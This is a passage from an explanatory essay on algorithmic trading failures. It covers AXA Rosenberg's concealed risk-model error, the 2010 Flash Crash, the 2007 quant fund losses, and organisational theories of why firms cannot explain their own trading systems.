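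Suppose, for example, that the oil industry has a risk of 20%, which the Risk Model sends as 0.20, and each oil company has a further risk of its own of 30%, which it sends as 30. Without the conversion, the Optimizer reads the industry risk as 0.2%, a hundred times too small. It will still avoid putting all the money into one oil company, but it will treat holding 20 of them as low-risk. Spreading the money equally over 20 companies reduces the company risk to about 7% (30% ÷ √20) but does not reduce the industry risk, which they share. The portfolio's true risk is about 21%, the square root of 20² + 7², but the Optimizer calculates it as about 7%.

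A portfolio like this would look reasonable, with many companies and no single large holding. The simulations the firm ran before releasing the new version did not reveal the error, and no one independent of the programmers checked their code. The Optimizer kept producing complete portfolios, so there was no crash or error message to investigate.

An employee found the mistake in June 2009 while working on the next version of the Risk Model. He compared its results with those of the existing version, noticed something unexpected and traced it to the missing conversion. By then the error had been live for 26 months. (Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) cites court papers that date it to January 2007. Perhaps the programmers wrote the code in January and the firm began using it in April.)

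After June 2009, a few people understood the fault and kept it from everyone else. One employee wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman and the model's original programmer, told him and his colleagues to keep quiet and wait for the next version, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). When the employee asked whether the chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

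Clients had complained that their portfolios performed badly and were too heavily invested in certain industries, and the firm's London researchers were meanwhile testing the model to find out why. By August the researchers were close to finding the error, and in early September some of the employees who already knew about it admitted that it existed.

On 24 September the firm's investment committee approved a change to the model that corrected the error for American portfolios. Some members did not know that there was an error or that they were voting to fix it. At a board meeting in October, a director asked why the model was underperforming. Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in it. The chief executive learned of the error only in late November, after the firm had corrected the remaining portfolios, when an employee felt compelled to tell him.

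In July the firm told one client that market volatility explained the poor results, and in August it told another that the model's controls on common factor risk were working. It did not tell clients about the error until 15 April 2010, two weeks after SEC examiners had arrived at its offices. In its letter to them, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error*, the firm said that common factor risks had been "significantly underrepresented". The SEC said more bluntly that the error had "effectively eliminated" a key component for managing risk.

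At AXA Rosenberg, only Rosenberg and a small informal group around him had full access to the model's code, whereas Two Sigma had let too many people change its models' parameters. Restricting access is a sensible protection against tampering, but it left AXA Rosenberg's directors, compliance staff and chief executive relying on the people whose work they were supposed to check. The research centre that maintained the model was also outside the firm's internal audit programme, although the firm told clients that its internal controls covered the centre.

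The SEC's account, like its order on Knight, comes from settlements. Its description of private meetings is still fairly credible, partly because a senior executive at the firm cooperated with the investigation. The SEC took no action against him in return, according to its *AXA Rosenberg*.

The firm paid $216.8 million to clients and a $25 million penalty. The SEC announced that Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The firm paid another $65 million in a separate settlement with investors.

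### Why the returns did not reveal the faults

A client's account shows what the portfolio earned, but not what it would have earned without the fault. To find the cost of the error, AXA Rosenberg had to hire the economics firm Cornerstone Research. For each month and each account, Cornerstone estimated how much extra exposure to common factors the error might have caused and how that exposure had affected the return. It assumed that the account would have reinvested the difference. It found estimated losses in 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 portfolios, averaging about $357,000 each. The total of $216,806,864 is an estimate despite its precision, because no one could observe the returns the portfolios would have earned without the error.

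AXA Rosenberg required staff to tell senior managers about any breakdown in risk controls that cost $25,000 or more. The error cost more than 8,000 times that. But until somebody found it, staff could see only that portfolios had done badly, so they had no breakdown to report. Even after June 2009, the research centre made only rudimentary estimates of the error's effect.

Returns are also too noisy to reveal a modest fault quickly. Suppose a fund's return, measured against its benchmark, typically varies by σ percentage points from year to year, and a fault costs it *c* points a year. After *T* years, chance alone will typically move the average annual return by σ/√*T*. If the fund's managers want the fault's effect to be twice as large as that before they take it seriously, they must wait

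*T* = (2σ ÷ *c*)² years.

With σ at 5 and *c* at 1, the managers will wait 100 years for the fault to stand out. Even a fault that costs 5 points a year takes four years. The calculation understates the wait, because it assumes that the managers know what the fund would earn without the fault.

Someone watching only Two Sigma's firm-wide result would have had little reason to complain, because the losses were small relative to the firm and reportedly outweighed by gains. The $165 million lost over 21 months was less than 0.3% of the firm's $60 billion, although the share was presumably larger in the funds that bore the losses. Bloomberg, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, put the unexpected gains and losses together at $620 million. West Side Spirit gives roughly $450 million of gains and $170 million of losses, the same total. On those figures, the altered models left Two Sigma's funds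 about $280 million better off.

People tend to investigate losses and accept gains. A modeller whose forecasts suddenly earn much more has done what the firm hired him to do, and his manager may be paid partly on the same results. But an unexplained gain is as good a sign of lost understanding as a loss of the same size, because in both cases the model is doing something its owners did not intend. In the shipping example, doubling the position increases both the gains in good months and the losses in bad ones.

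AXA Rosenberg's returns were poor during the financial crisis, when many funds were losing money and market volatility was a believable excuse. Volatility was probably part of the cause, since the SEC found that the error accounted for only some of the underperformance. A client who compared the fund with others could easily have blamed all of it on bad luck. The complaint about industries was much more informative, because a client can check how much of a portfolio is in oil companies on any given day, without waiting to see whether oil rises or falls.

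Both firms eventually found their errors through checks that did not depend on returns. AXA Rosenberg's employee compared two versions of the Risk Model, and Two Sigma monitored its parameters directly. Market luck does not affect such checks, so a single run can reveal an error that might not be apparent from decades of returns.

AXA Rosenberg could have made such a comparison in 2007 with two imaginary portfolios, one of 20 oil companies and the other of 20 companies from 20 unrelated industries. If we use the invented figures from earlier and assume every industry is as risky as oil, a working Optimizer would have estimated their risks at about 21% and 8%. The faulty one would have estimated both at about 7%.

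## Who can explain what happens when many firms' algorithms interact?

Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg could find their faults by examining their own software. But an algorithm can do exactly what its developers intended and still produce results that nobody at the firm can explain, because the results also depend on what other firms' algorithms are doing.

The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss over the next 20 minutes or so. No news explained either move. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, took almost five months to publish their staffs' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

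### How the Flash Crash unfolded

The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or about $55,000 that afternoon. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), whereas American shares trade on many exchanges.

Markets had been "skittish all day" because of bad economic news from Europe, as CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) put it in *Crash Cart*. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager, later named as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the firm had needed more than five hours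 to sell the first 75,000 contracts when it made a sale of similar size, partly by hand, within the previous year.

The first buyers were fast trading firms, other intermediaries, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This carried the selling from the futures market into the share market.

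Fast firms rarely hold large positions for long. By 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000. With few other buyers left, they then traded largely with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but together ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The joint report likens this to passing a hot potato.

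Meanwhile, many firms' own trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They told investigators that the prices might have been bad data, and that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave a firm with only one side of a deal. These were good reasons to pause, but each firm that did so left fewer buyers for the rest.

By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. CME's chief executive, Donohue (2010), in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, described the last half second of the fall. Sales of about 1,100 contracts, worth some $58 million, took the price down by 12.75 points, or 1.2%. The last 6 points took five milliseconds, as the market filled stop orders for about 400 contracts. (A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically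 once the price falls to a set level.)

One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which paused trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 points. During the five-second pause, firms could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each day. The first price was 1,056.75, slightly above the low, and within three minutes the E-mini had risen more than 40 points.

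Nobody had worked out the cause of the fall by then, and the large sale was still going on. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while prices were rising.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, although the New York Stock Exchange had restricted trading in it more than a minute and a half earlier. Donohue believed that orders had moved to other exchanges, which had no matching restriction. Some market makers had left placeholder quotes there, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 price. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

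### A seller that speeds up with the market

The joint report put much of the blame on the 9% rule. A seller who follows such a rule assumes that a busy market can absorb more selling. But volume also rises when fast firms pass the same contracts back and forth, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an algorithm has to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the previous minute's volume, and other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own. In the first minute it sells 900. Its own sales then add to the volume, and so does any trading they set off. If each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the original sale, then:

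next minute's sales = 9% × (10,000 + *m* × this minute's sales)

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Sales in the 1st minute | Sales in the 10th minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 900 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
| 10 | 900 | 5,862 | 16 minutes |

The order finishes almost five times as fast in the last row as in the first, although nobody wants to buy and keep any extra contracts. If *m* is above about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), sales keep growing until the order is complete.

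In real trading, *m* would change from second to second. Because *m* depends on other firms' software, the seller's staff could have known the 9% rule perfectly and still been unable to say whether the sale would take 16 minutes or 76. A cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have made the sale last at least 75 minutes, and the staff could have set it without knowing *m*.

### Did the large sale cause the crash?

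CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the official account on the day it came out. It pointed out that the sale made up less than 9% of the volume traded while it was under way, and less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the sale happened as prices rose, and other traders did not know its total size. CME had an interest in defending its customers and its market, but nobody seems to have disputed these figures.

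Part of the gap between 5% and 9% may come from the rule itself, because if volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the last minute's volume is only 4.5% of this minute's. A share of total sales is also a poor measure of pressure on the price when much of the total comes from fast firms reselling what they have just bought, whereas Waddell & Reed was selling without buying anything back.

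*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, measures net selling using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how large a position they built up. During the fall, the accounts that were mainly selling that day sold 33,944 more contracts than the accounts that were mainly buying bought. The large sale came to about 35,000 contracts over the same period, roughly the size of the whole imbalance. This does not prove that prices would have held up without it, because other traders would have behaved differently too.

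The fast firms could not have absorbed an imbalance of that size. On the four days studied, the 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

The study also tested whether the high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash. For each second, it related the change in their holdings to their existing holdings and to price changes over that second and the previous 20. It then checked whether this relationship changed while prices were falling on 6 May. Almost nothing changed for the high-frequency traders, but the relationship shifted significantly for the slower market makers. The fall lasted less than 14 minutes, so the test could have missed a small or brief change.

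If the result is right, a high-frequency firm that reviewed its program that evening would probably have found that it had traded much as it did on Monday. The firm would have had no fault to repair, but it still could not have explained the crash.

Unchanged behaviour can still do harm. An earlier version of the research, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The later version is more cautious, but still reports that they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the halt, as prices dropped further. On ordinary days, too, they tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell. *‘Flash Crash’* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a short summary of the work, notes that traditional market makers do not trade like this.

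These studies are not an independent check on the joint report. The report drew on a preliminary version of the same research, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Nanex, the data firm whose theory about Knight did not match the SEC's findings, made the more basic objection that the large seller never sent orders that would trade immediately at the best available price. If the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, it is harder to see how it could have driven the price down. However, Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Their data came from Waddell & Reed itself, so their finding is probably the better evidence.

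### When the links between markets break

Menkveld and Yueshen argue instead that the seller was mainly a victim. Normally, a large seller of E-minis can reach buyers in the share market through arbitrageurs, who buy the futures and sell SPY. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller "only meets local buyers", as Menkveld (2017) puts it, and must accept a lower price for the same number of contracts.

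Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices in different markets began to diverge before the crash, and that the shares whose links broke first were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, someone could in principle have bought E-minis for over 1% less than SPY was selling for. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the crash cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2–6% of the value of its order.

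The sequence supports the explanation in *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), since a cause has to come before its effect, but the same sequence could occur if arbitrageurs had grown nervous about a fall they already saw coming. The published study calls its evidence "suggestive". *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) also found that the splitting of trade among many venues helped to explain the most extreme price moves. That finding fits what happened to Accenture's shares, but it concerns how far the prices of particular securities fell rather than what started the fall.

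When arbitrageurs stop trading, a seller can't find the problem by looking for a fault in its own software. Staff at Waddell & Reed would have needed to compare E-mini and SPY prices continuously to notice that they had diverged, and still would not have known why the arbitrageurs had stopped. Yueshen suggests that a measure of price gaps across markets could give investors three to ten minutes' warning. That would have been long enough to suspend a sale, but he and Menkveld developed the idea from a crash they already knew about, and a useful measure must also avoid false alarms on ordinary days.

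In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found another break between markets. Reports of some SPY trades arrived later and later, so anyone relying on them saw out-of-date prices. The delays began around when prices started to plunge. Once the delays reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately.

Traders may therefore have returned because they could trust the data again, rather than because of CME's five-second halt. The two events happened too close together for their timing to show which one brought traders back, and the halt may have helped the reporting system catch up. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary and say the delays may have been only a symptom of heavy trading.

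Heavy message traffic alone was probably not enough to cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Markets were under similar stress that afternoon and prices followed a similar path, but without the sudden plunge and rebound.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice alleged a new contributing cause. They said that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His large sell orders were priced far enough above the market that they were unlikely to trade, but other traders could see them and might conclude that many people wanted to sell.

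Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like these move prices. They measured the balance between buy and sell orders at each of the ten price levels that CME publishes on either side of the market, and checked whether it predicted later prices on a variety of days. In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up far from the market price, consistent with Sarao's alleged conduct. But orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices.

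They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that he could not have foreseen it. They found that the joint report's explanation, a large and aggressive sale in an already unsettled market, could account for the data. In a simulation they built, such a sale can produce a crash, though they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

Their test measures what usually happens, but 6 May was an unusual day. If other firms' algorithms monitored distant orders for signals and withdrew in response, Sarao's orders could have mattered. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule this out afterwards, because analysts do not have the specifications of the algorithms running that day and cannot rerun the day without Sarao or without the 75,000 contracts.

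Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. His plea established that he had placed deceptive orders, but not how much they contributed to the crash. Yueshen wrote a few years later that the crash's true cause was still not understood.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Interactions between firms can also unfold over days. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that used statistical models to pick shares suffered the worst losses in their history. Many were market-neutral, meaning they owned shares they expected to do well and shorted an equal value of shares they expected to do badly, so that gains and losses from movements in the whole market would roughly cancel out. For most of the week there was little sign of trouble in the wider market.

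According to the funds' risk models, losses like these were practically impossible. The *Financial Times* quoted David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, which ran some of the funds, as saying that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much returns typically vary. If returns followed the usual bell curve, even one such day would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so the models had almost certainly left something out.

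Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that the missing factor was the other funds. Suppose two funds both own shares in a brewery and have shorted shares in an airline. The first fund needs cash, so it sells its brewery shares and buys back the airline shares. The brewery's price falls and the airline's rises, and the second fund loses on both, although it has not traded and neither company has published any news. If the second fund then cuts its own positions to limit the loss, its trades move both prices further, and a third fund with the same positions loses money too.

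Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds held, so they simulated a simple strategy that they thought would resemble some of the funds' trading. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better:

weight of share *i* = −(1/*N*) × (yesterday's return on share *i* − yesterday's average return)

*N* is the number of shares. If the average return was zero, a share that fell 3% gets a positive weight and one that rose 3% gets an equal negative weight. The strategy makes money when yesterday's moves reverse and loses money when they continue, as they would if a large fund took several days to sell its holdings.

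The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, but only 0.13% a day in 2007. Khandani and Lo inferred that competition had reduced the profits and that real funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. They therefore also calculated the results for a fund with $4 of shares owned and $4 of short positions for every $1 of its own money:

| August 2007 | Without borrowing | With borrowing |
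|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With borrowing, the fund would have lost about 25% in three days. If it had held on through Friday, its loss for the four days would have been about 7%. A manager who closed the positions on Thursday night would have contained the loss but missed the recovery. Selling was right if the model had stopped working, but waiting was better if other funds were selling in a hurry. The manager could not tell which was happening by studying the fund's own code.

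Khandani and Lo inferred from this pattern that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had quickly sold off a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to meet demands from its lenders. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money, and some had to sell as well. Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this, because when a forced sale pushes prices away from their usual level, they tend to return once the selling stops. If bad news had made the shares worth less, there would have been no reason for them to recover so quickly.

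Even so, Khandani and Lo presented the explanation as a hypothesis, inferred from public prices and a simulated portfolio. Several kinds of shock might hurt a strategy that bets on reversals, and they assumed that their simulated strategy resembled those of the real funds.

In a 2011 follow-up, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades and simulated portfolios built on five common measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price. The results pointed to a short burst of selling on 1 August 2007, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. They also suggested that market makers had cut back from 8 August, which would have made the losses worse. The hypothesis is more convincing with these results because it now includes specific hours when someone should have been selling. But the trade records do not name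 the seller, and Khandani and Lo could not say who it was.

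## Why do firms run strategies their managers cannot explain?

Nobody could have explained the Flash Crash from one firm's records, because much of the cause lay in how different firms' software interacted. That reason doesn't apply to Knight, Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg, where the faulty code and parameters were the firms' own. Sociologists and practitioners have suggested several reasons why a firm might still be unable to explain its own trading, including that the firm has arranged things that way.

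### Keeping staff from knowing too much

A fast trading strategy is easy to steal. An employee can download a firm's code in minutes, and may not need the code if the idea behind it is simple enough to remember. Ken Griffin, the chief executive of the trading firm Citadel, has remarked on "how many important ideas can be expressed in two sentences".

*Organizational Ignorance* (Lange, 2016) describes secrecy between colleagues at high-frequency trading firms. Lange observed five firms, for between a few hours and six weeks, and drew on 82 interviews with traders, compliance officers, lawyers and technology suppliers. Traders worked behind screen filters, and in some firms behind walls, so that colleagues could not read their code. When Lange sat beside traders and asked how their systems worked, they often said they did not know.

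At first she suspected them of hiding the answer. An industry lawyer told her that they might really not know. One trader later said that he knew in theory what should be in the software that ran his strategy, but he could not have written the code and would not understand it if he looked at it.

The lawyer described two ways of organising a team. In a horizontal team, the trader and the developers build the strategy together and can all see the whole code. In a vertical team, the trader turns an idea into a formula, and developers, who may work for several traders, each write part of the program without seeing how the parts fit together. In either case, a separate team sets the limits on prices and losses.

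The fastest firms mostly use vertical teams. Their code has to be short and simple to run quickly, so a departing employee who had seen all of it could easily rebuild it for a rival. A firm with a complicated strategy risks less by letting a whole team see it.

A partner at a company that runs technology for trading firms told Lange that in some cases the head of trading knew which products an algorithm traded but not what it was doing.

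Firms also have contracts that forbid employees to take secrets with them when they leave, but a lawyer who had once run a trading firm thought these were of little use. Theft is hard to prove, and by the time a firm proves it, a competitor is already using the strategy. A firm can instead keep employees from seeing the code, so that they cannot take it.

A firm that expects to lose its programmers has a reason to limit what each of them learns, so staff turnover can reduce understanding before anyone leaves. Interviewees said the drawback of vertical teams was that people could not learn from one another and the firm did not accumulate knowledge. Some firms compromised by showing employees more of the code the longer they stayed. When someone leaves a vertical team, the firm presumably loses the only person who knew that part of the program well, although Lange did not measure this.

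Some of the ignorance Lange observed was an act. One trader switched off the screen showing his code before letting her watch him trade, because he did not want colleagues to see him sharing it. When she met him alone after hours, he explained in great detail how he had built the system. Traders' claims of ignorance are therefore unreliable. Lange also combined scenes from different firms to protect her sources and did not aim to generalise, so her study cannot show how common the problem is.

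A firm that divides up its code can still understand it if managers can quickly bring together the people who wrote the pieces. One of Lange's informants said that the vertical model made it easier to comply with regulation, because managers knew who had worked on which part and when. But one chief executive asked Lange what she had learned from his traders, and said there was no way they would reveal their intentions to him.

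Secrecy also limits what brokers know about their clients' algorithms. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study based on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, reports that firms testing a client's algorithm see little of how it works, because clients protect their intellectual property.

Of the failures described so far, AXA Rosenberg's fits this explanation best, since only a small circle could see the model's full code. The fit is still imperfect, because the managers in Lange's study kept employees apart, whereas at AXA Rosenberg the people inside the circle kept information from the managers. Two Sigma had the opposite problem, and nothing in the SEC's account of Knight suggests that secrecy played a part.

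### Too complex to foresee, too fast to stop

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory in the 1980s, after studying the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because of two features:

- Complex interactions are unplanned or unfamiliar sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand.
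- Tight coupling means that each part's output feeds directly into the next part, with so little slack that people have no time to step in.

On this view, managers cannot explain a failing system because nobody could have foreseen the combination of events, and the damage is done before anyone works out what happened. Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would help much. They add parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and they can make people overconfident.

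Min and Borch (2022) apply the theory to financial markets in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. They conclude that automated markets have both of Perrow's features. American shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, where algorithms respond to one another's orders in microseconds. Most of these algorithms follow fixed instructions, but their combined behaviour is often unpredictable.

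Research has found about 14 small flash crashes in American markets on an average trading day. Most pass almost unnoticed, but they happen too often to easily blame each one on an unusually bad manager.

Knight's failure resembles a normal accident in some ways, but it is poor evidence for Perrow's claim that good management cannot prevent such accidents. Moving a counter in 2005 and reusing a flag in 2012 did harm only in combination, and an attempted repair made the harm worse. But Knight had not taken ordinary precautions, such as having a second technician check the installation.

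The theory is also hard to test. It predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so a firm that trades safely for ten years does not refute it.

Perrow did not apply normal accident theory to every disaster. He denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident and blamed human actions, including wrongdoing by financiers. By the same reasoning, AXA Rosenberg's error no longer qualified as a normal accident from June 2009, when people who knew about it began to conceal it. Even before then, the theory fit the error poorly, as it did Two Sigma's, because both firms had many months to step in. The theory fits the Flash Crash much better.

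### What a careful firm does

Another group of researchers studied why some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting crews, do dangerous work for years with few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and concluded that good organisation can control the risks of complicated technology. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two of the school's leading writers, identified five habits that these organisations share.

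Min and Borch looked for these habits at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades its own money, mainly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). They interviewed 18 of its people, visited the firm three times and read 324 pages of internal documents.

The firm's most revealing incident happened in February 2017, when a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the fast transatlantic cables run by Tyler's network supplier. The supplier had laid them far apart so that one accident would not cut both. Tyler's trading system was unaffected because it ran on a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois, but staff in London could no longer monitor its orders at full speed.

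Staff learned from an automatic alert that the network was down, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had written in advance. He switched to a manual monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided it was not quite fast enough, and used the kill switch. This took almost 30 minutes. The network came back about 12 hours later. Staff then checked the system, reconciled every order, and kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. They also wrote a post-mortem covering the cable and their own response.

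According to Min and Borch, trading firms routinely use the kill switch when their losses are excessive. Tyler used it when the firm had lost no money but could no longer watch its trading closely. This standard still didn't require full understanding, since staff can watch every order without knowing why the system sent it.

Knight's record looks very different when set against the same five habits:

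| Habit | Tyler Capital in 2017 | Knight in 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking hard for failures | Treated the loss of monitoring as serious although trading was normal | Did not act on 97 error emails |
| Distrusting simple explanations | Considered what else a network fault might mean | Repaired only the system and the exercise involved in its 2011 error |
| Paying attention to operations | Tracked the network as well as the trading system | Relied on a position monitor that fell behind in heavy trading |
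| Preparing to recover | Followed a written procedure and reviewed its response | Had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router |
| Letting experts lead, whatever their rank | The head of trading led, not the machine-learning specialists | Unclear, because the SEC did not say who made the decisions |

In autumn 2018 Tyler also hired an American law firm to run a mock enforcement case. Tyler's staff invented a combination of faults in which its strategies interacted badly, built up large positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was not working. They had to relax some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers then questioned Tyler as a regulator would and judged its protections "extremely strong", but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

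Tyler is only one firm, and the absence of a disaster there does not prove that its habits prevented one. It let the researchers name it, perhaps hoping to set a standard for the industry, so it had an interest in looking good. Min and Borch checked what they heard against documents and other staff's accounts, and concluded that the firm's commitment was genuine, but they also think it had gone further than most trading firms.

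Its response was also slow compared with the software. Half an hour was acceptable in normal trading, but Knight's whole malfunction lasted 45 minutes. Min and Borch expect that Tyler would have acted faster in a real trading failure. They also quote Paul Scharre, who has written about autonomous weapons, on a basic problem with applying the high-reliability approach to automation. The approach depends on people, who are not there while the machine is operating. Trading firms would therefore need to build some of these habits into automatic controls.

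Another weakness of the older high-reliability studies is that they mostly covered public bodies with few competitors. Aircraft carriers, for example, don't have to compete on price with rivals that skip safety checks.

Good practice inside firms can also make a market less stable, as the automatic trading pauses did during the Flash Crash. Min and Borch trace some of those pauses to a routine check, in which many trading firms compare the fast data they buy directly from exchanges with the slower public feed. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were late by about 0.008 seconds on average, but its public data for several shares was more than 20 seconds late. The mismatch caused many firms' systems to stop trading. According to the official report, these pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash, but other researchers disagree.

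To reduce this problem, Min and Borch suggest reconsidering when market makers may withdraw. One agreement at the London Stock Exchange required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam venue excused them altogether in extreme volatility. But a strict duty to keep trading would forbid a market maker to stop, as Tyler did, when it could not see its orders properly. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance the need to keep market makers trading against the need to let them stop in such cases.

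They recommend using both theories, which seems right on the evidence so far. Better organisation would probably have prevented Knight's failure or ended it sooner, but no single firm could have avoided being caught in the Flash Crash by organising itself better.

AXA Rosenberg is a problem for the high-reliability school's advice to let experts lead, because that advice works badly if the expert has something to hide. An employee looked for faults, found one and reported it, as the school would recommend. But the firm's greatest expert on the model was also its chairman, and he told the employee to keep quiet.

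### Who gains from a repair?

Perhaps managers could understand their systems but do not think it is worth the cost. A modeller who improves a forecast can point to the extra profit, but when an engineer prevents an accident by deleting old code or restricting access to a database, there is no visible result.

Suppose a developer has a month to spare. She can improve a forecast and add £300,000 to the year's profit, or she can delete some old code that has a 1% chance of causing a £50 million loss that year. Her bonus is 10% of any extra profit. The owners have £20 million in the firm and cannot lose more than that. Before the bonus comes out of the profit, the average gains are:

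| Who gains | Improving the forecast | Deleting the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | £30,000 | £0 |
| Owners | £300,000 | £200,000 (1% × £20 million) |
| Owners and creditors together | £300,000 | £500,000 (1% × £50 million) |

Deleting the code does the most good overall, but neither the developer nor the owners would choose it. The owners ignore the part of the loss that would fall on their creditors.

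The best interview evidence for this explanation concerns spending on controls rather than pay. In *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a senior manager said that when brokers see the price of the market data they need to monitor their own trading, most of the time they "try to cut corners as much as possible". Another questioned how closely his firm wanted surveillance staff involved in its trading. A compliance officer said that few people outside the trading desks and the developers could explain even in basic terms what each algorithm did. These are individual opinions from a small sample recruited through professional contacts, but the speakers had little to gain from criticising their own industry.

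Two Sigma's failure fits this explanation best, since the firm paid one modeller very highly while leaving its database open. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and a bonus scheme alone does not explain why managers ignored warnings from staff.

Incentives are a more convincing explanation when a firm risks other people's money than when it risks its owners' money. Owners have good reasons to prevent disasters. Min and Borch point out that many algorithmic trading firms are small and trade their owners' money, which encourages close supervision and dependable software. Knight's shareholders would have gained enormously if the firm had spent a few hours deleting Power Peg. At Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg, however, the losses fell first on clients, and the firms repaid them only later.

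Old code is a particular problem because the harm it can do is invisible until something activates it. Knight planned to remove Power Peg only when it needed Power Peg's flag for a new program.

Smaller firms often buy their algorithms because they cannot afford to develop them. Buying also makes sense when a regulation changes, because it is cheaper for one supplier to update its software for 100 clients than for each client to do the work. But *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* concludes that pressure on costs leads some firms to rely too heavily on suppliers to test algorithms and choose their settings. It also cites a 2016 study by Nathan Coombs, based on 15 individual and group interviews in Germany, in which some small firms openly broke the country's high-frequency trading law because they did not understand algorithms that others had developed.

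Knight, Two Sigma and AXA Rosenberg built the failed systems themselves, so buying algorithms from other firms does not explain these three failures. It may explain smaller ones that never led to an enforcement order.

### Is it enough to limit the losses?

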